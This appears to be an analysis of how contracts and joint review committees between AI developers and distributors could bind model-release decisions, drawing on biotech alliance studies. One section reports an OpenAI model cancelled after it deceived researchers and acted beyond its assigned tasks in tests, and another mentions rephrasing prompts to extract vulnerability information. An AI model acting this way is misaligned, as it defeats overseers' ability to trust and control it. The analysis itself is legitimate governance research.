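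Deciding what a refusal should cover is hard because a company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Suppose the committee blocks a model, and the distributor privately uses it to generate training data for another model that it sells. The distributor has obeyed a ban on releasing the first model, but some of that model's faults may have passed into the second. This worry is realistic, since FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. However, a decision that covered every model with some trace of the blocked one would give the developer a veto over a competitor's products, which no distributor is likely to accept. The contract therefore has to list the uses that a refusal blocks, and the refusal will not prevent the distributor from making any use that the list omits.

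Beyond the two companies, a joint review body's decision has to bind only those who can run the model without the host's help, such as a subsidiary with its own copy of the weights or another cloud company with its own licence. Customers who reach the model through its host lose access when the host switches it off. Snap built its My AI feature on OpenAI's API, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Amazon Bedrock to reach the models behind its voice assistant, so a review body would not need to bind Snap or DoorDash.

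The more serious gap for OpenAI is now other cloud companies, which a promise by Microsoft does not bind. Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models after the April amendment, and Google could do the same if it reached a deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). A licence condition covers more companies than a promise by Microsoft, because the owner of intellectual property can act against anyone who uses it without permission, including companies that never signed the contract. But the condition does not restrict a company whose own licence permits the use, so OpenAI would need to include it in each distributor's licence.

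Each company's chance of discovering a breach depends on how much it can see of the other's business, and the distributor can usually see more. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. FTC staff found that cloud companies could see developers' revenue and customer numbers, in one case every week. A developer whose partner runs a copy of its model may see much less. Outsiders see even less. For example, Microsoft did not publicly confirm that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 until March 14, 2023, weeks after the launch.

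To prevent a release or cut it short, the other company needs to learn of a breach within days. If it learns later, a newer model may already have replaced the one in question. It could still claim damages, but the public would already have been using the model. Even so, a company may comply without anyone monitoring it if it expects a breach to come out eventually, as the test in India did when an employee told OpenAI's director about it.

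For the largest partnerships, the most doubtful premise is that anyone would apply the consequence. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, according to GeekWire, and Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company. If OpenAI cancelled Microsoft's licence because a chatbot launched a month early, it would harm a company that is both one of its largest shareholders and its main cloud supplier. Microsoft would know this, so the threat might not deter it.

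The AGI clause is a good test because its consequence was severe. OpenAI originally licensed only technology developed before AGI, so reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to later models. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors, according to documents described in press reports that Willison quotes. In October 2025, the companies extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI and gave an expert panel the job of verifying any declaration. Six months later, they removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off. Both companies agreed to each change, and nobody else could object. A safety rule could be changed or removed in the same way. If two companies can amend their contract whenever they like, each can hold the other to its terms, but the terms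 don't stop them from agreeing to release a dangerous model.

Some contracts make the consequence of a breach automatic, so it does not depend on a partner's willingness to enforce it. Under Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic pays the rent for chips with notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9 percent interest in normal conditions and 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", according to Rijo. Broadcom can charge the higher rate without threatening to end the relationship. A release contract could work similarly, for example by automatically suspending the licence for one model while leaving the rest of the alliance intact.

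A distributor with no contractual power to stop its partner may still be able to do so by alerting the government. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon's researchers had tested Anthropic's Fable model after its release and found that rephrasing a question could make it reveal information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon reportedly took this finding to the White House, and an export control followed. Some reports suggested that Amazon had told Anthropic first. Amazon's judgment was still not binding, since officials could have ignored it, and some analysts questioned its motives because it competes with Anthropic. A joint committee would at least guarantee the developer a chance to respond before the government acted.

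### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. During internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, The News International, 2026).

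OpenAI's refusal to release the model was a decision about its own release. If Microsoft had thought filters could fix the problems and wanted to put the model in one of its Copilot products, its ability to do so would have depended mainly on who had the weights and what the licence covered. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft wanted to release the model, and its reputation would have given it good reasons not to sell one that had deceived OpenAI's testers.

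| Does Microsoft have the weights? | Does its licence cover product use of an unreleased model? | Effect of OpenAI's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Microsoft cannot release the model and has no right to |
| No | Yes | Microsoft has to wait, but might sue for the weights |
| Yes | No | Microsoft could release the model, but without a licence |
| Yes | Yes | None, unless another term of the contract blocks the release |

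The October 2025 summary gives Microsoft some support on coverage. Microsoft's licence was for "models and products", with no stated requirement that OpenAI release them first, and Microsoft kept its rights to model weights. But the summary classes "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, which has separate terms. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit clearly into either category, because OpenAI intended it for the public until September, and for internal use at most after that. If the category depends on OpenAI's current intention, OpenAI could move a model out of the main licence by shelving it, but it couldn't do so if the original intention counts.

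Even classifying the model as research might not protect OpenAI, because Microsoft also has rights to research. The summary defines research as confidential methods for developing models and does not specify whether Microsoft may sell a product based on a research model. On the natural reading, the guardrails would not have helped either, unless GPT-6.1 Astra counted as a post-AGI model.

On the public terms, then, OpenAI's refusal would not clearly have bound Microsoft. Settling the question would require several facts that the companies have not disclosed:

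- when Microsoft's rights to a new model begin, which could be at the end of training, on delivery of the weights or at OpenAI's first release;
- when OpenAI has to deliver the weights, and whether it may hold them back while it investigates a safety problem;
- whether Microsoft may use research models in products;
- whether a refusal by OpenAI or the Deployment Safety Board suspends the licence, breaches a promise or has no contractual effect;
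- whether the guardrails survived the April 2026 amendment, and who judges them.

The date by which OpenAI must give Microsoft a model's weights probably matters most in practice. If OpenAI can keep the weights until it has decided to release the model, it doesn't need to go to court to stop Microsoft from deploying it. If it must deliver them earlier, it would have to breach its contract to withhold a model it considers unsafe.

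## Joint steering committees in biotech alliances

Microsoft and OpenAI have not published how their joint board votes or what effect its decisions have. Much more is public about drug alliances, because US securities rules require listed companies to file their important contracts. Companies usually black out prices and other sensitive figures first. Researchers have used such contracts to study what joint committees may decide, when companies create them and, to a limited extent, whether they help.

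### The Warner-Lambert–Ligand committee

In September 1999, Warner-Lambert and Ligand agreed to look for drugs that act on estrogen receptors. Ligand would do the research, and Warner-Lambert would pay for most of it. Warner-Lambert also bought about 7 percent of Ligand's shares at the same time. A Joint Research Committee directed the scientific work before human trials, on terms that Gilson and colleagues describe in detail.

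| Subject | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| Members | Three from each company |
| Chair | One of Ligand's members |
| Meetings | Every quarter |
| Voting | All decisions unanimous |
| Powers | Control of the research plan |
| Information | Prompt disclosure of discoveries, monthly reports on compounds, and records open to inspection |
| Disagreements | Ligand's chief executive and the president of Warner-Lambert's pharmaceutical research division try to resolve them in good faith within a fixed period; after that, the companies can turn to the law |
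| End of the committee's role | Completion of the research phase |

The companies had equal numbers of committee members, so Warner-Lambert could not outvote Ligand, a much smaller partner whose work it was funding. Warner-Lambert still had more power, because the project would end after the first fifteen-month research period unless Warner-Lambert gave notice that it wanted to continue. Ligand's scientists could oppose their partner at any quarterly meeting, but they also had to persuade it to keep paying. A developer that depends on its distributor for computing power would be in a similar position, whatever its share of the votes.

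Because decisions had to be unanimous, neither company could impose a research plan on the other. Many alliance contracts achieve the same thing by giving each company one vote, however many of its members attend. These rules differ in effect when people within one company disagree. Suppose two of a distributor's three committee members want to release an AI model and the third, a safety specialist, objects. If every member has to agree, the specialist can stop the release. If the distributor has a single vote, the other two can cast it in favor, and the developer may never learn that anyone objected. Individual vetoes protect better against a company that ignores its own experts, but they also let one stubborn or mistaken person hold up both companies. Companies that prefer a single vote each could at least require the committee to record every dissent.

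Alliance contracts usually set a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and require at least one member from each company. This prevents one company from calling a meeting at short notice and approving a release by itself, but it also lets a company that expects to lose the argument prevent a decision by staying away. Staying away helps that company only if it prefers the default outcome, which is what happens to the release if the committee decides nothing. A distributor can block a model that needs the committee's approval by not attending, while a developer can use its absence to get a model released if the default is to go ahead unless the committee objects.

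The contracts also commonly require minutes that both companies approve. These matter when someone misreports a decision. Hagey reports that Helen Toner checked which GPT-4 additions the joint board had approved, which she could hardly have done without a record.

Quarterly meetings suited Warner-Lambert and Ligand because screening compounds and testing them before human trials takes three to six years on average. AI companies work to much shorter deadlines. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only a month or so before its planned release, and a quarterly committee might not have met in that time. A release committee needs a way to meet whenever a model is ready for review.

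Members of a joint steering committee need enough seniority to commit their company and enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence, and few people have both. Large alliances therefore often divide the work. Senior managers sit on the joint steering committee, while specialists sit on subcommittees for development, manufacturing and sales and refer the disputes they cannot settle to the senior managers. Warner-Lambert and Ligand needed subcommittees less because their joint committee dealt only with research. An AI committee could similarly have one group examine the model and another examine the distributor's product, as long as the people who decide on the release see both sets of results. When Microsoft reviewed Bing Chat separately, the results were not shared in this way, at least with OpenAI.

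### Where the committee's powers stopped

The joint committee recommended which compounds to pursue, but Warner-Lambert then had "sole discretion" over which products to develop, which to submit for regulatory approval, and when, where and how to sell them. Ligand no longer had a vote at that stage, though Warner-Lambert had promised to pursue development diligently.

Gilson and colleagues attribute the change to money and expertise. Human trials cost far more than the earlier research, Warner-Lambert was paying for all of them, and it knew more than Ligand about regulators and markets. If AI companies followed the same logic, the distributor would control the release of any product it paid for, ran and sold. That is close to what happened with Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's warnings.

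This division of power is easier to defend for drugs than for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approves only about 20 percent of the drugs that enter human trials, so many drugs fail after a research committee has finished its work. The committee did not need a say over the launch because the compound still had to pass trials and regulatory review before reaching the public. An AI release committee that copied the contract in full would lose its authority at launch, when it is needed.

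Most alliance contracts also bar the joint committee from amending the contract, excusing a breach or adding to either company's obligations. The members are usually scientists and managers, and their employers do not want them to make costly new commitments in a meeting. But this restriction can weaken a safety review if the contract defines the committee's powers too narrowly. Suppose a committee decides that a distributor must first offer a new model to a small group of customers for a month. The distributor has to comply if the contract lets the committee set conditions on a release. But if the committee may only review test results, the distributor can argue that the condition adds an obligation.

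The same bar can also protect the review by preventing committee members under pressure to meet a launch date from exempting a model themselves. Waiving the review requirement would change the contract, so an authorized signatory from each company would have to approve the exemption in writing.

### How regular review could build trust

Courts can seldom settle disputes about how to run a research project, because judges have no good standard for deciding which experiment was worth trying. Gilson and colleagues argue that companies still write elaborate procedures into their contracts because following them helps the partners learn about each other. Meetings, reports and disputes show each company how competent its partner is and how it behaves in a disagreement. A company that changed partners would lose this knowledge, so the longer two companies work together, the more each has to lose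 by exploiting the other's dependence or secrets.

Suppose a company could make $5 million by using its partner's results in a rival project, and the partner would certainly find out and leave. Three months into the alliance, finding and getting to know a new partner might cost $1 million, so the company would still profit from cheating. After two years of working together, that cost might be $10 million, and the company would lose money by cheating even if nobody went to court.

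Gilson and colleagues call the arrangement that produces this knowledge the "contract referee" mechanism. The companies promise to share information, give decisions to a joint team that usually has to be unanimous, and each name a representative to resolve disputes. The representatives can find out whether a disagreement is honest before either company retaliates. A unanimity rule lets one company withhold its vote to extract concessions, but Gilson and colleagues see a benefit even in that risk, because a company that could do this and chooses not to gives its partner a credible sign of good faith.

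Gilson and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments in which about 40 to 60 percent of people returned cooperation and punished cheating, while a similar share acted out of pure self-interest. A company cannot be sure which kind of partner it has, so it is better off finding out over small matters, while it can still leave with little loss. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments tested individuals, not companies, but argue that the evidence may still apply because small, dedicated teams do the work in these alliances.

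The argument is plausible for joint research, but parts of it apply poorly to safety decisions. Gilson and colleagues expect managers to settle most disputes themselves because senior executives dislike subordinates who pass problems up. They suspect that managers fear explaining a failure to those executives more than they fear a lawsuit. In drug research, settling disputes at the lower level saves time, and a scientist who gives in about which compound to test next has probably done little harm. But a safety specialist who gives in to avoid annoying an executive may allow a dangerous model to be released. A release committee should therefore make objections easy to escalate, for example by automatically sending every recorded dissent to senior executives.

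Microsoft's test in India also shows how much the theory depends on information reaching the partner. The test could have shown OpenAI's directors early on how Microsoft behaved when a review stood in its way, but they learned of it only by accident. If OpenAI was already too dependent on Microsoft to respond, the difficulty of changing partners, which is supposed to deter cheating, protected the company that had broken the rule.

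Mutual dependence can also make reviewers lenient. Gilson and colleagues recognize that two companies that cannot easily replace each other may bluff and threaten to get a larger share of the gains. In a safety review, such companies might instead avoid conflict by approving each other's releases. Trust between two companies also won't restrain them if both want to release a dangerous model.

How much a company would lose by changing partners depends on what the partner contributes. Gilson and colleagues use the example of Apple's contract with SCI, one of several suppliers that manufactured Apple's computers. Apple could easily replace a manufacturer that only followed its specifications, but would lose more by dropping one that helped improve the design. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that only hosts a model has little leverage over a developer that sells through several clouds.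 A distributor that helps test models and build safeguards is harder to replace, so joint safety work might give the developer a reason to take the distributor's objections seriously.

### When cooperation ends

Gilson and colleagues do not expect trust to govern every stage of an alliance. Once Ligand had delivered a promising compound, Warner-Lambert no longer needed its cooperation. Warner-Lambert could then threaten to abandon the compound unless Ligand accepted lower royalties, and a large company could bear the delay more easily than a small one. The contract therefore gave Ligand an explicit right to develop a compound the alliance had selected, or to look for another partner, if Warner-Lambert decided not to develop it. This right generally applied unless Warner-Lambert was selling the compound for another use or had a competing product.

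AI partnerships may be less exposed to this problem because a developer that has handed over one model is usually already working on the next, so its distributor still needs its goodwill. In this respect, they resemble the Apple–SCI contract, under which the product kept changing, more than a contract to discover one group of drugs.

Even so, companies can use a contract to settle who controls the release itself, rather than rely on goodwill. Gilson and colleagues argue that explicit decision rights work poorly during joint research because nobody knows in advance what the companies will have to decide. By the end of the research, there is a specific decision to make, and the contract can state who makes it. Releasing an AI model is also a specific decision, so the companies can agree years ahead on who can block it.

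Ligand's right to take a rejected compound elsewhere would be a poor model for that agreement. It protected a small inventor from a partner that might feign disappointment to renegotiate the price. In an AI alliance, the same right would let a developer respond to a distributor's safety objection by offering the model to another distributor. Unlike a second drug company, that distributor would usually not need a regulator's approval.

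### What the studies of committees measure

Gilson and colleagues built their theory from three contracts, which they use "to frame, but not to prove" it. Three larger studies of biopharmaceutical alliances test some related ideas. *Mechanisms of hybrid governance* (Reuer and Devarakonda, 2016) examines when companies create joint committees. *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations* (Devarakonda and Reuer, 2018) examines how committees affect the knowledge that passes between partners. *Hybrid administrative interfaces* (Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues, 2024) examines when companies give authority to a committee and when one of them can take it back.

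| Study | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reuer and Devarakonda | Presence of a committee | Companies are more likely to create one when they will have to keep adjusting to each other |
| Devarakonda and Reuer | An outcome, the movement of knowledge | Committees help knowledge flow within the alliance and protect against its misuse |
| Hanisch and colleagues | Powers of a committee | Companies delegate more when they need to coordinate, and let one partner take over when a deadlock would be costly |

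The abstracts of these studies report the direction of each effect but not its size. For example, they are evidence that committees are associated with better protection of knowledge, but not that the difference is large.

Devarakonda's doctoral thesis, *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance*, finds that companies create committees more often when a partner could appropriate their technology, when the technology is more uncertain or when the work needs a lot of coordination. All of these conditions hold for the largest AI partnerships, whose members compete with each other while coordinating computing power, testing and launch dates. This suggests that such partnerships would tend to set up joint committees, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their joint board, so it is somewhat surprising that so little is public about equivalents elsewhere.

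However, both studies by Reuer and Devarakonda cover non-equity alliances, in which companies cooperate by contract without buying shares in each other or owning a new company together. The largest AI distributors do own shares in their developers. A shareholder gains when the developer's value rises, and it may have ways to influence the developer beyond a contract and a committee, such as a board seat. The findings may therefore apply better to a small developer's deal with a distributor than to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI.

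Devarakonda and Reuer (2018) found that committees protected against misappropriation, even though they bring a rival's staff into regular contact with confidential work. This was particularly true when the partner valued the knowledge highly or was well able to absorb it. One likely reason is that a committee gives people an official channel for exchanging information, so requests outside that channel stand out. The finding offers some reassurance to a developer that worries about showing test results to a competitor.

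Developers should not rely on this too heavily. A distributor's staff who learn that a certain training method failed cannot forget it when they return to work on their own company's model, and the developer may never be able to show that they used it. Information can also reach companies outside the alliance. *When friends are near foes* considers the risk that a company's secrets will leak to rivals near its partner, and suggests managing it with a steering committee. A cloud company that hosts models from several competing developers creates a similar risk, though it comes from sharing a supplier rather than from being located nearby.

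Hanisch and colleagues' work is the most relevant to binding decisions because it deals with power. Requiring a committee to reach consensus encourages the companies to share knowledge, but it can also lead to deadlock. Companies therefore tend to delegate decisions to a committee when they need to coordinate, and are more likely to return disputed decisions to one partner when a deadlock would cost more or put more at stake. A committee can thus seem to govern an alliance while one company has the final say over the most important questions. A deadlock over a flagship AI model would be extremely expensive, so if AI companies wrote their contracts as drug companies do, the release of such a model would be among the first decisions they took away from a joint committee.

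### Whether the committees deserve the credit

Companies consider a project's difficulty when deciding whether to set up a committee, so it is hard to learn whether committees help by simply comparing alliances with and without them. Suppose that 60 percent of easy projects succeed without a committee, and that a committee would raise the success rate of hard projects from 20 to 30 percent. If companies create committees only for hard projects, a researcher will find success rates of 30 percent with a committee and 60 percent without, and the committees will appear harmful even though they helped. Committees may also look more effective than they are if well-managed companies, which would do better anyway, are more likely to set them up.

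There is direct evidence, beyond the conditions in Devarakonda's thesis, that companies choose in this way. *Marshallian forces and governance externalities* (Devarakonda, McCann and Reuer, 2018) found that biotech and drug companies used formal governance more where local competition and knowledge leaks raised the risk of misappropriation. They used it less where strong professional bodies and a large local workforce in the industry supported personal networks. People who know each other through their profession may keep promises to protect their reputations, even without a contract that gives them a committee.

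If companies set up committees where the danger of misuse is greatest, alliances with committees should suffer more misuse, other things being equal. Devarakonda and Reuer found in their 2018 study of knowledge sharing that committees protected against misuse, so this kind of selection probably does not explain their result and may have hidden part of the benefit. But a company anxious enough to insist on a committee may also restrict access to its laboratories, train its staff and hire better lawyers, any of which could protect its secrets even if the committee did nothing.

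The conditions that influence who controls an alliance can also affect whether it succeeds. An article from The Business of Biotechnology describes research on alliances formed when biotech companies had trouble raising money elsewhere. Those alliances gave more control to the large drug company and were less likely to produce an FDA-approved drug. Perhaps the drug companies made worse decisions than the inventors would have. Or perhaps the shortage of money both weakened the biotech companies' bargaining position and left their research underfunded. The two explanations lead to very different advice about who should control a release.

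Choi and Contractor (2016), in *Improving Success in Collaborative R&D by Selecting an Optimal Alliance Governance Structure*, analyzed 269 biopharmaceutical alliances announced between 2000 and 2004. They scored each alliance by how much interaction its tasks required and how complex its contract was, measured partly by its page count. A joint research project, for example, scored higher for interaction than a simple licence. Moderately integrated alliances did best, which Choi and Contractor attribute to the costs of excessive bureaucracy and bargaining. A joint steering committee was only one possible element of integration, so the result does not show that a committee helps or that a stricter one would do harm.

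Their analysis accounted for differences such as company size, earlier alliances between the partners and the technical difficulty of each phase of research. That is better than a raw comparison, but it could not account for differences that nobody recorded, such as the scientists' private doubts about a compound. Companies evidently chose structures to suit their circumstances. In a related analysis of 237 alliances, Choi and Contractor found that partners chose closer integration when their countries' legal institutions differed more and looser integration when their cultures differed more.

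Evidence on how partners make decisions is similarly ambiguous. *Disentangling Alliance Management Processes* (Walter, Lechner and Kellermanns, 2008) studied 106 organizations in alliances. Performance was worse where decision-making was more recursive, which roughly means that people kept returning to earlier stages of a decision. Openness and "procedural rationality" had no significant relationship with performance, which is a reason not to assume that a thorough procedure will produce a good result. But poor performance could also cause recursive decision-making, since people have more reason to reopen decisions in an alliance that is already failing. In a safety review, reopening a decision can also be the right response to a new test result.

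There are few other studies that could settle the matter. Reuer and Klijn (2018), in *Governance of Hybrid Organizations*, noted that very little systematic research existed on steering committees in non-equity alliances. To isolate a committee's effect, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without one, where the difference arose for a reason unrelated to the projects' prospects, such as a change in the law that pushed only some companies into joint review. Records of what committees discussed and which decisions they changed would also help, since a contract shows only that a committee was supposed to meet.

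None of these studies measures safety outcomes such as injuries to patients or withdrawals of dangerous products. They count committees, classify powers, trace knowledge or assess the performance of an alliance. Commercial success cannot stand in for safety. Choi and Contractor, for example, counted a project as a success only if the companies decided to proceed to the next phase of research, so a project would have counted as a failure if its committee discovered a dangerous side effect and stopped the drug.

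## Which releases must be reviewed and what each side must disclose

A joint review body can rule only on releases that someone submits to it. A trigger is the event or measurement that obliges a company to submit a release. Regulators set the main checkpoints for a drug alliance, but an AI developer and its distributor have to write most of their own. If they write them badly, the review body's members may never hear of a release they would have stopped.

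### Possible triggers

The Deployment Safety Board used a capability threshold, which requires a review once a model can do something dangerous. This targets the risk directly, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs a review. Experts could also disagree in good faith about whether a model meets the threshold. For example, in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, a model is high-risk if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to a person with a science education who is trying to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The framework also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but sets no risk levels for either, so a threshold copied from it would not have covered the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

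A contract could instead require a review of every new model version. This rule is easy to apply, but it sends trivial updates to the committee along with important ones. A narrower rule would cover only substantial fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.

Other triggers depend on how a company uses the model. It might connect a chatbot to new tools, such as a customer's email, or let it work for hours without supervision. It might also offer the model to a new group of users, such as children, or test it on people outside the two companies. A distributor that runs the model can do any of these things without changing the weights, and the developer may not find out.

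A model can also become more dangerous when neither company changes anything, because people find better ways to prompt it and build better software around it. Microsoft repeats its initial screening at least every six months for the models its framework covers.

### Microsoft's one-third rule

Microsoft's framework sets an unusually exact threshold for screening fine-tuned models. Microsoft screens a model, including another developer's, if it fine-tunes the model with more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The unit of computing power is the floating-point operation (FLOP), an individual arithmetic step of training.

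Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Microsoft would have to screen its own version if the fine-tuning took more than 2 × 10^25 operations, so the rule would not apply to fine-tuning that took 3 × 10^24, or 5 percent of the original training compute.

Developers often keep the original figure secret. If Microsoft does not know it, the framework uses a default of one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This default would make the rule six times stricter in the example, but ten times looser for a model trained with only 10^24 operations. Microsoft intends it for frontier models, though, most of which are large.

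The screening tests general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model performs at the frontier, testers try to draw out everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. They then rate each tracked danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release.

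The rule sensibly covers a distributor that retrains a model so heavily that it has in effect built a new one, since that much extra training can add abilities the developer never tested. But computing power is a poor measure of some other risks. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and users can then get information the model previously withheld. The rule also does not cover an unmodified model that gains new tools or new users. And its wording leaves unclear whether separate rounds of fine-tuning count together, so a company that ran four rounds of 10 percent each could argue that it had never exceeded the threshold.

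The one-third rule determines only which models get the frontier screening, and Microsoft has other checks that should catch some of these cases. It repeats the closer examination if a deployed model's risks change materially, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes central oversight before release. But Microsoft's own experts decide whether to involve outside evaluators, and its executives or their delegates make the final decision on release. If a joint body adopted the rule as its only trigger, the developer would have no say over most of what its distributor did with a model.

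### Three difficult cases

The differences between triggers are clearest in cases where a company could plausibly argue that it was not releasing anything new.

| Trigger | Small public trial of an unfinished model | Minor version update | Shelved model that a partner wants to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Only if tests already show that the model reaches it | Only if the update reaches a new threshold | Yes, if the model is capable enough |
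| Any new version | Open to dispute, because the model is unfinished | Yes | Yes, unless the committee has already reviewed it |
| Substantial fine-tuning | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the partner retrains it |
| New tools or autonomy | Only if the trial adds them | Only if the update adds them | Only if the partner adds them |
| New user group | Yes | No | Yes, if customers receive it |
| Any test on live users | Yes | Only if the company tries it on some users first | Only if the partner tries it on customers |

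A live-user trigger works best for the small trial because nobody has to decide whether the trial is a "release". Under that trigger, Microsoft would have had little room to argue that its test in India was exempt. A contract could borrow wording from Microsoft's own terms for early-access previews of its Azure services, which let customers test a preview internally but forbid them to use it in a "live" operating environment or share it with anyone else. The contract should cover any live use, not only tests. Otherwise a company could avoid review by skipping the trial and releasing the model to everyone.

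Only the new-version trigger reliably covers minor updates. A full review of every update would be slow, but the companies could agree on a short review in which the developer lists what it changed and repeats the tests from the last full review. If the results are clearly worse, or the model can do something new, the update gets a full review. The short review would have suited GPT-4 Turbo, because people at OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether it needed a review.

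None of the triggers reliably covers a model that either company has withheld for safety reasons. A partner that used GPT-6.1 Astra privately to generate training data would have no live users and might not change the model. The contract therefore needs another trigger for any use of a withheld model.

### Who decides whether a trigger applies

The one-third rule shows why neither company should decide alone whether a release needs review. The developer knows how much computing power went into the original model, and the distributor knows how much it used for fine-tuning, so neither can work out the ratio without the other's figure. Most of the other triggers also depend on facts that only one company has.

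Each company also has a reason to decide which releases need review in a way that suits its own interests. A company in a hurry will tend to conclude that its release is exempt, and a distributor with a competing model may conclude that every update by the developer needs a lengthy review.

One solution is to separate notice from review. A company would notify its partner of every new version, fine-tuned model, added tool, new user group and live use, on a form short enough to complete in an hour. The partner would then have perhaps five working days to request a review, and the release could not go ahead during that time. The companies could exempt a release sooner only by agreeing in writing and recording their reasons. A partner that is also a rival could still request reviews to cause delay, so the contract would need to limit how long each one takes. The procedure also wouldn't prevent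 both companies from avoiding a review if they wanted to, though the written exemption would show who had approved it.

### Formal and real authority

Even if every important release reaches the committee, its members may have little influence over the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A superior can overrule a subordinate, but will usually accept the subordinate's proposal if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart, which gives the better-informed subordinate real authority.

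Their model describes a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects. In a release decision, the committee takes the superior's place and the developer, which runs the tests and proposes a release plan, takes the subordinate's. Let *E* be the probability that the committee finds out for itself which plan is best, and *e* the probability that the developer does. The committee's preferred plan is worth *B* to it, and the developer's preferred plan is worth a fraction α of that on average. Before the cost of investigating, the committee can expect:

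*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The first term covers cases in which the committee is informed and chooses its own plan. The second covers cases in which only the developer is informed and the committee approves the developer's proposal. If *E* is 10 percent and *e* is 90 percent, the committee makes its own choice in only 10 percent of cases, even though it has the right to decide all of them. It approves the developer's choice in 81 percent, and in the remaining 9 percent neither side knows enough to propose anything. If the committee's members ran their own tests and raised *E* to 50 percent, the committee would make its own choice in half the cases and approve the developer's in 45 percent, provided the developer investigated as hard as before.

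Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer checks improve behavior. A safety review involves both situations, because closer checks should discourage a developer from hiding a failed test but might also make it less willing to search for dangers that nobody has thought of. The contract should therefore list the minimum tests that the developer must run, however much testing the review committee does.

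The tendency to approve also depends on the basic model's assumption that even the developer's favorite plan leaves the committee no worse off than doing nothing. That assumption fits safety decisions badly. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the serious options would do harm, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses information that rules that option out. A release committee should likewise have the right to refuse when evidence is missing. The evidence has to be what Aghion and Tirole call "hard", meaning that the other side can verify it. A summary of test results is soft information unless the committee can also examine the records or repeat the tests.

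Giving a committee binding powers can make its members less well informed, because a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may keep quiet to avoid being overruled. In the model, the developer gains from a better-informed committee only if β is greater than *e*, where *e* is the probability that the developer knows its best plan and β is the fraction of its best outcome that it can expect when the committee chooses. A developer that is 90 percent likely to know its best plan, and expects half of its best outcome from the committee's choice, does better by withholding information. It would have less to lose by sharing information with a committee that could only give advice. Companies that make the committee's decisions binding therefore need to require disclosure, because they cannot rely on the developer to volunteer it.

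Superiors also lose real authority when they are overloaded or have to decide quickly. Both findings favor short reviews for minor updates, which leave committee members more time for more important models. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that someone whose project the superior might reject could submit it late to leave less time for checking. A committee would be wise to scrutinize last-minute submissions more closely.

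The model is only an approximate guide, because neither company on a shared committee is subordinate to the other, and each has information the other lacks. When several superiors with different aims share authority, each may have more reason to investigate for itself, but the subordinate may also be able to play them off against each other.

### Drug-safety data agreements

When two drug companies develop or sell the same new medicine, they normally sign a pharmacovigilance agreement, a contract that sets out how they will exchange reports of side effects and other safety data. They do this in large part because of regulators. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* allows the company authorized to sell a medicine to delegate its safety work but not its ultimate responsibility, so that company needs its partner's reports to meet its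 own legal duties.

Exelixis' *Form 10-Q/A* (2016) describes how the American company licensed its cancer drug cabozantinib to the French company Ipsen for sale outside the United States, Canada and Japan. The companies had 60 days to sign a pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring) agreement, and in any case had to sign it before the European marketing authorization passed to Ipsen. An AI contract could similarly require the companies to agree on data sharing before the developer hands over the model's weights.

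Exelixis keeps the global safety database, which collects both companies' reports on the drug. It must ensure that Ipsen can get the data it needs to meet its legal duties, and cannot hand the database to anyone else without Ipsen's consent. *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement (“PVA”) required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2022), a position paper from the trade association Medicines for Europe, describes this as the usual arrangement for new drugs. Reports always go from the licensee to the inventor, and also the other way if the licensee's regulators require it. One exception is a clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Adverse Event Reporting Clause in Contracts* that makes AMAG, which sold a drug invented by Palatin, solely responsible for the database.

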